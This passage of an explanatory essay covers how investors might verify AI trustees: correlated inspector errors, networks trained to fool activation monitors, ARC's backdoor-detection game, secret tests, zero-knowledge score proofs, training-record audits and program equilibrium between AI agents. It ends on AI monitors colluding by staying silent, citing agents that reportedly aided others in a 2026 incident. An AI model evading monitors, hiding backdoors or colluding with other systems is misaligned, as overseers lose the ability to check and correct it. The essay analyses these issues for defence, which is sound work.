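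Haklay and colleagues designed a test of this kind for claims that several attention heads do the same job. If two heads really do, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the output. For each pair, the researchers exchanged the weights that determine where a head looks, and separately those that determine what it copies. They averaged the two changes in the model's predictions to get a distance between the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance from the others in its group and b its average distance from those in the nearest other group. The head's score is

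s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which approaches 1 if the groups are tight and well separated, and is negative if the head would fit better elsewhere. These are the average scores for five circuits:

| Circuit | Random groups | Human experts | Agent | Single reading of fixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
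| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Contents of boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups beat random ones on every circuit but never did as well as the experts' groups. Nobody had to judge whether an explanation sounded right, and reciting a published paper would help the agent only if the paper was correct.

Such tests can support causal claims. The investor, or someone independent, has to draw the interventions at random from a stated set. By the rule of three, a run of correct predictions then puts an upper limit on how often the inspector's explanation is wrong on that set. Even a perfect score on investments up to 100 would not show what unit B does at 200.

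### Several inspectors

The investor could hire several inspectors and refuse to invest if any of them objects. If each misses a hidden tendency with probability m and their misses are independent, the chance that all k of them miss it is m to the power k. Now suppose that a share c of hidden tendencies is invisible to all of them, perhaps because they learned from the same data. For the rest, each inspector misses independently with probability u. The chance that all k miss is then

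c + (1 − c)uᵏ,

where c + (1 − c)u = m, so that each inspector still has the same overall miss rate. For m = 20%, the results are:

| Number of inspectors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if c = 1% | All miss, if c = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.6% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 5.01% |

If one trustee in ten has a hidden tendency, a trustee that passes five independent inspectors has about a 1 in 28,000 chance of having one. That could satisfy an investor who needs p to be 0.9999, if the trustee otherwise keeps its promises. If all the inspectors miss the same 5% of hidden tendencies, adding more inspectors cannot bring the chance below about 1 in 180.

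Language models seem to share many errors. In one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different developers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement on errors for models answering legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing at random among four options would do about as well.

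These studies measure how often models give the same wrong answer, not how often inspectors overlook the same fault. AuditBench offers some evidence on the latter. Its agent with only chat access succeeded in 35.5% of runs on average. If every run on every model had that chance of success, two runs would both fail 42% of the time. On the model biased against AI regulation, where the agent succeeded in 1 run of 16, two runs would both fail about 88% of the time. Repeating an inspection therefore adds little when the agent is unlikely to find the fault.

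Changing the method helps more. Petri's summaries raised detection of agreement with users who are wrong from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but lowered detection of another behaviour from 60 to 37. Inspectors from different developers may also have different interests. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their alignment tests on each other's public models. Such exchanges make one developer's bias less likely to decide the result, but the investor still has to trust that the inspectors don't miss the same problems and won't collude.

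### A weaker inspector that people understand

The investor could instead choose a simpler inspector that people have studied closely, such as a small network with sparse weights. That would reduce doubt about its motives and hidden faults, but a weaker inspector probably misses more. In OpenAI's neuron study, more capable models wrote explanations that scored higher on average. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 did improve an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8, but the researchers again told it which faults to treat.

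People might be able to certify the trustee through a chain of inspectors. They would certify a small model, which would certify a slightly stronger one, and so on up to the trustee. Errors can add up along the chain, as they can across the steps of an explanation. The chain also depends on each model recognising the faults of a stronger one, and nobody has shown that a model can do this when the stronger one tries to hide them.

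A weak inspector can more safely do the routine work of drawing the test cases, running the interventions a stronger inspector proposes, and recording every result, including the unfavourable ones. The investor then doesn't need to trust the stronger inspector's account of its experiments, but still depends on that inspector to look in the right places and report what it finds.

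## Committers who design a network to pass inspection

Inspectors measure their miss rates on networks that nobody built to pass that inspection. A committer who knows the test can choose a network to pass it, and the measured rates then no longer apply. Researchers have trained networks so that activation monitors miss behaviour they should catch.

The same problem arises when a bank scores loan applications. *Performative Prediction* (2020) describes it as a game called strategic classification, in which an institution announces a rule and the people it judges then change the features the rule uses. The bank estimated its error rate from earlier applicants, who were not responding to the new rule. According to *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), the result is a feedback loop between users and institutions, although most earlier studies covered only a single round.

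### What a pass is worth

Suppose one committer in ten is dishonest, and inspection passes 99% of honest networks and 10% of dishonest ones. Of 1,000 networks, 891 honest ones and 10 dishonest ones pass, so the chance that a passing network is dishonest is

10 / (10 + 891) = 1.1%.

If dishonest committers adapt until 90% of their networks pass, the chance becomes

90 / (90 + 891) = 9.2%,

which is almost the 10% that the investor faced before the inspection. An investor who needs p to be 0.95 could rely on the original test, if honest networks otherwise keep their promises, but not on the same test after committers have adapted.

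A committer may need no skill to adapt to the test. If the committer can run it privately, and each dishonest network has an independent 10% chance of passing, training 22 networks gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that passes and can be submitted alone.

A certificate that investors trust also attracts more dishonest committers. In the trust game, ignoring the cost of training, a dishonest committer's expected profit rises from 3 to 27 when its chance of passing rises from 10% to 90%. An honest committer expects just under 15, so paying for a readable network would no longer signal honesty.

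| Share of committers who are dishonest | Share of dishonest networks that pass | Chance that a passing network is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9.2% |
| 30% | 10% | 4.1% |
| 30% | 90% | 28% |
| 50% | 90% | 48% |

In the last case, even the investor who needs only 2/3 should refuse.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can win against someone who designs a network to deceive. Their work at ARC concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a change that makes a network behave differently on one input, the trigger, and almost nowhere else. The game uses a class of functions that answer yes or no, such as "keep the promise" or "break it":

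1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

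The attacker knows the defender's method. The defender has a complete description of the function and can also run it on random inputs. A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

In the trust game, f could be a trustee that always pays, and f* one that keeps the money in just one game. The defender only has to judge the game that has arrived, like the third party who held the 30 until a probe had read the trustee's activations. The researchers chose this easier task because cryptography can hide a backdoor from any feasible inspection of the network alone.

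The defender can win only if the trigger is chosen at random. Suppose two trustees behave differently only when the investor entrusts 137. An attacker who could choose the trigger could call either trustee the original, and the defender would have no basis for telling them apart.

### Defence with unlimited computation

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable confidence is

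max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor" and d is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, suppose every trustee in a class keeps its promise up to some limit and breaks it above that. For one investment, either answer is possible. For two, no trustee in the class breaks its promise on the smaller and keeps it on the larger, so d is 1. For neural networks, ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains, d is similar to the number of weights.

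The defender runs the function it received on a sample of random inputs and uses the answers to learn a new function. It repeats this with new samples, then runs all the new functions on the input in question. If most of their answers differ from the received function's answer, the defender reports a backdoor. Inputs that trigger a rare backdoor seldom appear in a sample, so the new functions tend to answer as the received function would have without the backdoor.

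Suppose d is 1,000 and the two functions differ on at most one input in a million. The proof uses samples of about 200,000 inputs, and each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which the functions differ. Each fresh function has an error rate of at most 0.5%, and with enough votes the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games. If a network has 100 million weights and d is also about 100 million, the same confidence requires the two functions to differ on at most about one input in 100 billion.

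Rarer breaches are therefore easier to catch, whereas in ordinary testing they are harder. To differ from f on so few inputs, f* has to be an unusual member of its class, and learning from samples tends to produce a more typical one.

### Defence with limited computation

The exact version of this method takes exponential time, so the researchers also asked what a defender can do in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

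| Class of functions | Can a defender win in polynomial time? |
|---|---|
| Any class that someone can learn from examples in polynomial time | Yes, by learning and voting |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, with all inputs equally likely | Yes, in about the time of one run |
| Boolean circuits of polynomial size | No, under certain cryptographic assumptions |
| Boolean circuits that are also shallow | Unknown |

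In all the "yes" cases, ε also has to be small enough. Boolean circuits are arrangements of logic gates, unlike the circuits that interpretability researchers look for in networks.

The defence for decision trees inspects the tree itself. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and the leaf at the end of the path gives the output. Suppose each tree has 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁶⁰. If f and f* reach the trigger's leaf after a and b questions, they disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all those questions. Those inputs make up at least a share 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of the total, which can't exceed ε, so a + b must be at least 60 and one of the paths must have at least 30 questions. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in f less than once in a million times, so the long path is almost certainly in f*. The defender only has to count the questions on the trigger's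 path and report a backdoor if there are 30 or more.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function reached its answer. They have few other examples, and a Boolean formula constructed by Thomas Read shows why such defences are hard to find. The formula contains a single planted exception, yet every gate receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time. An inspector who checked the gates one by one would see nothing unusual, but rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the exception.

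### What this implies for large networks

Boolean circuits and neural networks are essentially equally expressive, so under the same assumptions no practical method can detect every backdoor in large networks of unrestricted design. This is a worst-case result, so some methods could still work on most networks or on designs with a simpler structure.

ARC is mainly interested in deceptive alignment, where an AI system behaves well in training so that it can act differently later. In that case the "attacker" is ordinary training, which is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the construction in the proof, although ARC thinks a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. An investor has more reason to worry, because a committer can hide a breach deliberately.

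The encouraging result for unlimited computation is also less useful to the investor because it depends on a random trigger. A committer would choose the most profitable trigger, such as the game in which the investor entrusts everything.

The construction that defeats the defender uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. This supports ARC's case for watching training as well as studying the finished network.

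### Tests that the committer can't prepare for

An inspector can keep the test secret. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a system for checking that developers follow rules on training large models. The developer has to commit to its records without knowing how the verifier will check them, so the verifier can collect secret methods. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which doesn't disclose all its ways of detecting nuclear activity.

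Suppose an inspector has 20 methods for detecting a breach, and each works unless the committer has prepared to hide the breach from it. After receiving the weights, the inspector picks three methods at random. A committer who has prepared for ten of the methods escapes detection 10.5% of the time, and one who has prepared for 18 escapes 72% of the time. These figures apply only if the committer gets a single attempt, since each result reveals something about the test that could help in the next attempt.

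When the test is secret, committers can't check their networks against it beforehand. Even honest committers may fail because they had to guess what it looks for. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) cites research on the "price of opacity" when a classifier is secret, and a finding that releasing part of the information can improve accuracy.

Even if the inspection methods are public, the inspector can choose the test inputs after the committer has fixed the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for this. The inspector first announces how it will score the model. The committer then sends a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and the inspector chooses the test texts only after receiving it. Finally, the committer reports the score with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed weights produced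 the score and reveals nothing more about them.

In benchmarks of the main operations, producing a proof took 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1–1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. The committer gives up only the freedom to change the weights after seeing the test.

The proof gives the investor only a certified score on the chosen texts, for a copy of the network with its weights rounded to integers. The usual limits of testing still apply.

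### Records of how the network was trained

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that a developer sign a digital fingerprint of the training data, settings and starting weights. A verifier could later repeat all or part of the training from the stored records.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed checks that require less computation. The developer hands over the data, the code and the weights saved at regular intervals. A fingerprint of the data, combined with a short random number, determines the starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing one example changes both. This makes it hard to invent a different training history that leads to the same network.

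The verifier then relies on the fact that a model fits data unusually well just after training on it. If the developer says that certain examples came just before a saved set of weights, the model's performance on them, compared with unseen text, should improve sharply at that point. The verifier can also rerun the training for suspicious intervals and compare the results. Apart from the retraining, the new tests add about 1.3% to the computation used for training. On a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, they could distinguish honest intervals from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

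The tests can miss small edits to the weights and modest additions of data in a few intervals, either of which could insert a backdoor. They also don't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data can't be listed in advance because it depends on what the network does. That excludes networks like the Sokoban and maze players and any trustee that learned by playing the trust game.

A cryptographic proof of the entire training run would close some of these gaps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports progress towards such proofs, but Liang and colleagues cite a system that needs about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, which isn't a transformer. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take more than six months.

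The committer reveals trade secrets. To limit this, Shavit suggests giving the verifier only fingerprints and running the checks on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The inspector gets the kind of information ARC's theory requires, and could derive its own explanation of the network instead of relying on a cherry-picked one. The inspector still has to recognise what in the record would lead to a breach.

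### Building the agent together

The investor and the committer could also build the agent together. They would agree on the data and code, watch the training in a place that both can monitor, and transfer the money to the new agent only when both are satisfied. They could design the agent to return all deposits if either side failed to pay its share. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, similarly argue that the United States and China should jointly back a single laboratory.

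Joint construction prevents the committer from choosing, out of many networks, one that looks good under inspection. It assumes that both sides understand the process well enough to notice tampering and can agree on what the agent should do. The committer must also share control of the design and reveal most of its secrets. The finished network can still have faults that neither side wanted, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to run to the right. The investor therefore still needs to inspect it, but inspection error rates measured on ordinary networks become relevant again.

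The parties also have to make sure the agent they built is the one that acts. *Proof of Collusion*, an online discussion, points out that an AI could create a cooperative agent, prove things about it, then ignore it and act uncooperatively itself. One participant suggests preventing this with secure enclaves (protected areas of a chip), secure boot (which checks a computer's software as it starts), and audits of chip factories. The same problem affects every other form of inspection.

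### Retraining by the inspector

The defender's method in ARC's game suggests how an inspector might be able to remove a breach without finding it. The inspector chooses inputs, runs the committer's network on them, trains a new network on the answers, and has the investor deal with the new network instead. If the breach never appears in those answers, the new network can't learn it directly from them. Training the original network further is a weaker remedy, because a hidden behaviour can survive it.

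This assumes that the inspector's sample contains no breaches and that the new network behaves well outside it. If the sample covers only investments up to 100, the new network's response to an investment of 200 depends on how it generalises. The committer no longer controls that response, but nobody has checked it. The committer also gives up the network it designed, perhaps loses some of that network's ability, and remains responsible for promises that a different network will carry out.

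Christiano and colleagues also cite a proof that a defender can remove a certain type of backdoor without detecting it. The proof applies only to models whose answers change smoothly as the input changes.

### Penalties after discovery

Choi and colleagues assume a developer that will lie only if it probably won't get caught. Cryptographers call this a covert adversary. A weak inspection can work against such a committer if the penalty for failing it is large.

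Suppose 90% of dishonest networks and 99% of honest ones pass, and every committer whose network fails pays a fine F. Ignoring training costs, the expected profits are

dishonest committer: 0.9 × 30 − 0.1F = 27 − 0.1F

honest committer: 0.99 × 15 − 0.01F = 14.85 − 0.01F

so honesty pays better when F is above 135. At that level, an honest committer loses an average of 1.35 to false alarms.

The fine could instead apply only after a broken promise. If a court identifies and punishes a breach with probability q, and the committer is otherwise sure to pass inspection, the committer does better by being honest when the fine F is above 15/q. The threshold is 15 if punishment is certain and 150 if the chance of punishment is one in ten.

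Both calculations assume that the committer can pay the fine and that someone can enforce it. Regulators can fine or prosecute a company, as Shavit notes, but no court may have authority over a state that breaks an agreement. A committer that owns only 50 can't pay a fine of 135 in full, so the investor would have to ask a third party to guarantee the remaining 85.

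## Whether mutual transparency would let advanced AI systems cooperate

In the trust game, only the trustee has to convince the other player that it will keep its word. If both players are software, each could inspect the other before acting. Some researchers think this mutual transparency would let AI systems make conditional promises, such as "I will cooperate if you will", without relying on courts or reputations to enforce them.

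Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities (episode 49 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, 2026). The charity could publish the system's source code and announce that it runs this code. Oesterheld calls games between programs that read each other "quite a literal direct model of how these interactions could go", but adds that the model wouldn't apply if the charity kept its code secret. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) extend the idea from source code to neural network weights in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, although they consider full transparency unrealistic in most settings.

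### A dilemma between two programs

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players can either take 1 for itself (defect) or give the other player 3 (cooperate), and each cares only about its own total.

| A player's own choice | Total if the other cooperates | Total if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting brings 1 more whatever the other player does. Both therefore defect and get 1, although both would get 3 by cooperating.

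Now suppose that each player submits a program that chooses for them, and that each program receives the other's code before choosing. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this concept in 2004. In the simplest cooperative example, both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Both players then get 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

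This program is fragile because it requires an exact match. Oesterheld told Filan that an extra space would break it, as would writing the same rule in a different order, so the players would have to agree on the text beforehand. The problem is worse for trained networks, because two networks that behave alike can have different weights, and a single changed weight fails the test. Two copies of one model would pass, but copies that serve different owners usually have different instructions, which also affect their choices.

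### Cooperation by proof

Critch and colleagues analyse a more flexible program, which they call "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches every proof of up to k characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. No opponent can exploit it, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

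It is harder to see what happens when two of these proof-seekers meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require a proof that the other has a proof, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues put the question to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect. In fact, both cooperate if k is large enough. The argument uses a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that would be true if someone could prove them:

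1. Logic allows a sentence to refer to its own proof. Let S be the sentence "If S has a short proof, both programs cooperate."
2. Suppose S has a short proof. The programs can then prove S, and can also prove that S has a short proof. Together these give a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Each program cooperates once it finds such a proof. So if S has a short proof, both cooperate. This is exactly what S claims, so S is true.
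4. The first three steps are themselves a short proof of S. Both programs therefore cooperate.

Let C mean "both programs cooperate" and □ₖC mean "C has a proof of at most k characters". The programs' design guarantees that □ₖC → C, and the theorem then implies that C is provable for every sufficiently large k.

The same reasoning makes two copies of a friendlier-looking program, "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", defect against each other. The program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, but each copy finds such a proof. Critch and colleagues could only conjecture what would happen between this program and a proof-seeker. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question for one proof system, in which the proof-seeker defects and the friendlier program cooperates. Full access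 to the code doesn't make the outcome obvious, even though each program is only a few lines long.

### When the other agent is a neural network

Careless inspection can be misleading even for short programs. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

A proof-seeker wouldn't make that mistake, but it defects against anything it can't analyse. Suppose it meets a trained network that would cooperate. Before cooperating, the proof-seeker needs to prove from the network's weights that the network outputs "cooperate" when given the proof-seeker's code as input. Compact proofs have so far worked only for very small networks, so the search would fail and the proof-seeker would defect. If the network cooperates anyway, the network gets 0. If it predicts the defection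 and defects too, both get 1 instead of the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation.

Critch and colleagues see an advantage in denying rewards to opponents made of "spaghetti code", because it gives designers a reason to build agents that others can verify. For a network's designer, that would mean accepting the drawbacks of a readable network. Critch and colleagues also argue that the result should extend beyond programs that search for formal proofs to any agent that can represent computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and reason about those derivations and the resources they require. They regard these abilities as features of general intelligence. An advanced AI might reason in this way, but it would still need a reliable conclusion about the other system's weights.

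The proof can instead be about how likely the other program is to cooperate. In this probabilistic version, each program cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other cooperates with at least that probability. For q of at least 0.5 and a large k, both cooperate at least 2q − 1 of the time, which is at least 98% for q = 0.99.

Suppose the two sides give up proof altogether and cooperate whenever the other's network passes an imperfect inspection. Let h be the chance that an honest network, which follows this rule, passes, and m the chance that a network which always defects passes. Against an honest opponent, the expected totals are

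honest network: 3h + (1 − h) = 1 + 2h

defecting network: 3m + 1

so honesty pays when m is less than two-thirds of h. If 99% of honest networks and 10% of defecting ones pass, the honest network expects 2.98 and the defecting one 1.30. An inspection far weaker than a proof would therefore be enough in this game. But if committers design their networks to deceive until 90% of defecting ones pass, a defecting network expects 3.70 and the cooperation collapses.

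Simulation could also replace proof, because running a network doesn't require understanding it. But if each program simulates the other, every simulation contains another, without end. A known remedy is for each program to cooperate without running a simulation in, say, 1% of cases, which ends the chain after about 100 levels on average. This takes little computation for short programs but a lot for large networks, and it fails if a network can tell a simulation from the real game.

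### Judging by similarity

If two neural networks each take the other's full model as input, one of them has to process a model at least as large as itself. This is difficult in practice because most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore give each agent just one number, which measures how different the two agents' policies are.

In their simplest example, each player chooses a threshold θ, and its policy cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than θ. The observed difference is

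|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z,

where Z is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate and get 3. Suppose one player lowers its threshold by 0.2 in order to defect more often. The real difference is now 0.2, so this player defects 40% of the time, but the other also starts to defect, 20% of the time. The first player gains 0.4 from its own defections and loses 0.6 from the other's, so its total falls to 2.8. Lowering the threshold doesn't pay. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium as well, if both players set their thresholds at zero or below.

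Oesterheld and colleagues then trained neural networks on a version of the game in which cooperating and defecting are both complicated functions that a network has to learn. Full cooperation scored −1 for each player and full defection −5. When the two networks took turns adapting to each other, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average score of −5.26 over 26 runs. The researchers then added an earlier stage that trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and randomly generated opponents. With this stage added, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage but partly unlearned this while adapting to each other in the second.

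Experiments show that networks can learn to cooperate without reading each other's weights, as long as something else gives them an honest measure of how similar they are. The measure in these experiments compared the two networks' outputs on a sample of inputs, so it would miss a difference that appears only on other inputs.

### Partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues study partial access. In their model, a transparency map τ turns the other player's program into a belief, which is a list of the programs it could be with a probability for each. A program adds up the probabilities of the ones it would cooperate with and cooperates if the total is at least α, its level of caution. For example, if the total is 70%, the program cooperates at α = 0.6 and defects at α = 0.8. Under this rule even the proof-seeker can be exploited, because the belief may be wrong.

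One theorem shows that transparency adds nothing to the original game's equilibrium outcomes if both players have "undetectable deviations" and the program equilibria don't involve randomisation. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program it submits and whatever it believes, it could take any action it wants by substituting a program that looks the same to the other player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, because a player would always gain by replacing a cooperative program with a defecting one that looks the same, since the other player's response wouldn't change.

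The theorem applies when a network can distinguish tests from the real game and the other side sees only its test answers. Inspecting the weights supports cooperation only if it reveals a difference that the tests don't.

In the experiments, players chose among eight short programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma described above, with every payoff reduced by 1. With full transparency, the game had three groups of equilibria: full cooperation, a mixture in which both players cooperate 61% of the time, and full defection. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chose the proof-seeker at least a ninth of the time. The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common, and every population ended in full cooperation.

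They then varied the transparency level, the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. One kind of signal compared the programs' behaviour and the other compared their code. Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a level of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. At α = 0.5, a level of 0.14 was enough with behavioural signals and 0.07 with code signals. At α = 1, cooperation required full transparency with either kind of signal, so partial inspection does not help programs that require certainty.

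These thresholds depend on the choice of eight programs, which both players know in advance, but nobody can list every neural network that a committer might submit. Some results also assume a particular answer to an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still allows full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains to connect their toy programs to large neural networks, and they expect mechanistic interpretability to help.

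### Language models that exchange programs

A language model could avoid showing its weights by writing a short program to act for it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models can read and write such programs.

The reading test used 239 human-written strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time after the researchers had removed comments and disguised the strategies' names. When they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, it was still right 84.2% of the time, so it didn't depend much on helpful names. Strategies that involve chance were harder to predict. Later models would probably do better, but nobody had written these strategies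 to mislead a reader.

In the writing test, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote a program for each of ten successive matches, and could read the other side's previous program before writing the next. Some copies were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception (the cooperative type), and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers then used the average payoffs to simulate which type would spread in a population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the pure payoff-maximisers displaced both.

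The evidence for program equilibrium is weaker than it may appear, because much of the cooperation may have come from repetition. Each match lasted ten rounds, so a program could respond to the other's previous move. The programs used the other side's code most in the first match and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. A single high-stakes game would have no earlier rounds to respond to.

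Delegation avoids the need to read weights when a promise is simple enough to write as code. In the trust game, the network could decide how to invest the money while a few lines of code, running on a third party's computer, return half of the proceeds. If the promise is to negotiate in good faith, a network still has to judge compliance, so the parties would still have to read that network's weights.

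As with a jointly built agent, the other side has to know that the program it read is the one that acts. In the forum discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code*, one participant suggests auditing logs, but points out that logs can show only that a program ran, not that nothing else ran alongside it. To address this, the auditor could require the machine to solve puzzles that use up all the computing power the program doesn't need. Another participant replies that a machine with a faster method than the auditor knows about would still have power to spare.

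### Private information

An agent that lets another inspect its network may reveal more than how it will choose. Suppose an AI is selling something for an owner who would accept as little as 40, and the buyer's AI is allowed to pay up to 60. If the buyer's AI can read the seller's limit, it can offer 41. Access to the weights also lets the other side copy the system or search for inputs that manipulate it.

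One reply is to make disclosure conditional. Each program could reveal its limit only after checking that the other will do the same, and the two would then split the difference, giving a price of 50. The programs could also negotiate inside a sealed environment that releases only the final price. Either arrangement protects secrets during the negotiation, but a buyer who knows its own limit and the pricing rule can work out the seller's limit from the price after the deal is done.

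Both programs also have to use their owners' true limits. Reading the seller's program shows that it received the number 40, but doesn't show whether the owner would have refused 39. The owner could instead enter 50 and get a price of 55. Mutual transparency therefore lets each agent see the other's rule, but doesn't verify the facts its owner supplies.

### Which bargain, and who commits first

Cooperation can take many forms, and the two sides may prefer different ones. Programs that read each other can support any outcome in which both players get at least what they could guarantee themselves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the first player could always cooperate while the second cooperates two-thirds of the time. The first then gets 2 and the second 3.33, while mutual defection would give each of them 1. The first would prefer equal cooperation, or the same arrangement with the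 roles reversed. If each player submits a program that accepts only that player's preferred outcome, both defect. Oesterheld and colleagues add that full transparency also creates equilibria that are worse for some or all players than those of the original game.

Their similarity measure reduces this problem. They prove that, under certain conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff if the game treats them alike and each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff. In their experiments, the two networks' final scores differed by only 0.04 on average. The proof doesn't extend to players with different resources or aims, and AI systems acting for different companies or states will usually differ in both.

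A player may also gain by refusing to read the other's program. Suppose two AIs have to divide 10 units and get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. One publishes a program that demands 8 whatever the other program contains. The other AI can read it, and its best response is to demand 2. If both publish such programs, both get nothing.

Suppose a share b of agents makes this blind demand, while the rest read the other program, give way to blind demands and split equally with each other. The average payoffs are

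blind: 8(1 − b)

reading: 5(1 − b) + 2b

and they are equal when b is 0.6. At that point each type gets 3.2 on average instead of 5, and 36% of meetings between randomly paired agents end with nothing.

An agent could respond by committing in advance to reject any demand above 6. It would lose 2 each time it met a blind demand for 8, but others who knew its rule would no longer benefit from making that demand. The rule deters them only if they see it before they commit. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit early, perhaps before either has inspected the other properly.

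### Collusion against a third party

Cooperation between two AI systems can be bad for everyone else. Developers sometimes have one AI system monitor another, or have two criticise each other's work. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would prefer that neither reports than that both do, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. Duclaux and colleagues treat their results mainly as a warning about this kind of cooperation. They cite reports that some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others during the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

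A developer who relies on such monitoring has reason to limit how transparent the systems are to each other. Duclaux and colleagues suggest treating what each system can learn about the other as part of the design. In their experiments, the less cautious programs cooperated fully when as little as 7% of the uncertainty about the other program's code was removed. Two systems built on the same model might start with much more information than that.

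The theorem about undetectable deviations also has a one-sided form that applies to an investor with an AI inspector. If the inspector can change its choice without the trustee detecting it, then in any equilibrium without randomisation the inspector does whatever is best for itself given the trustee's action. It will therefore report honestly if the investor rewards honest reports well enough. The investor should let the inspector read the trustee's network, hide the inspector's network and instructions from the trustee, and avoid an inspector built on the trustee's model.
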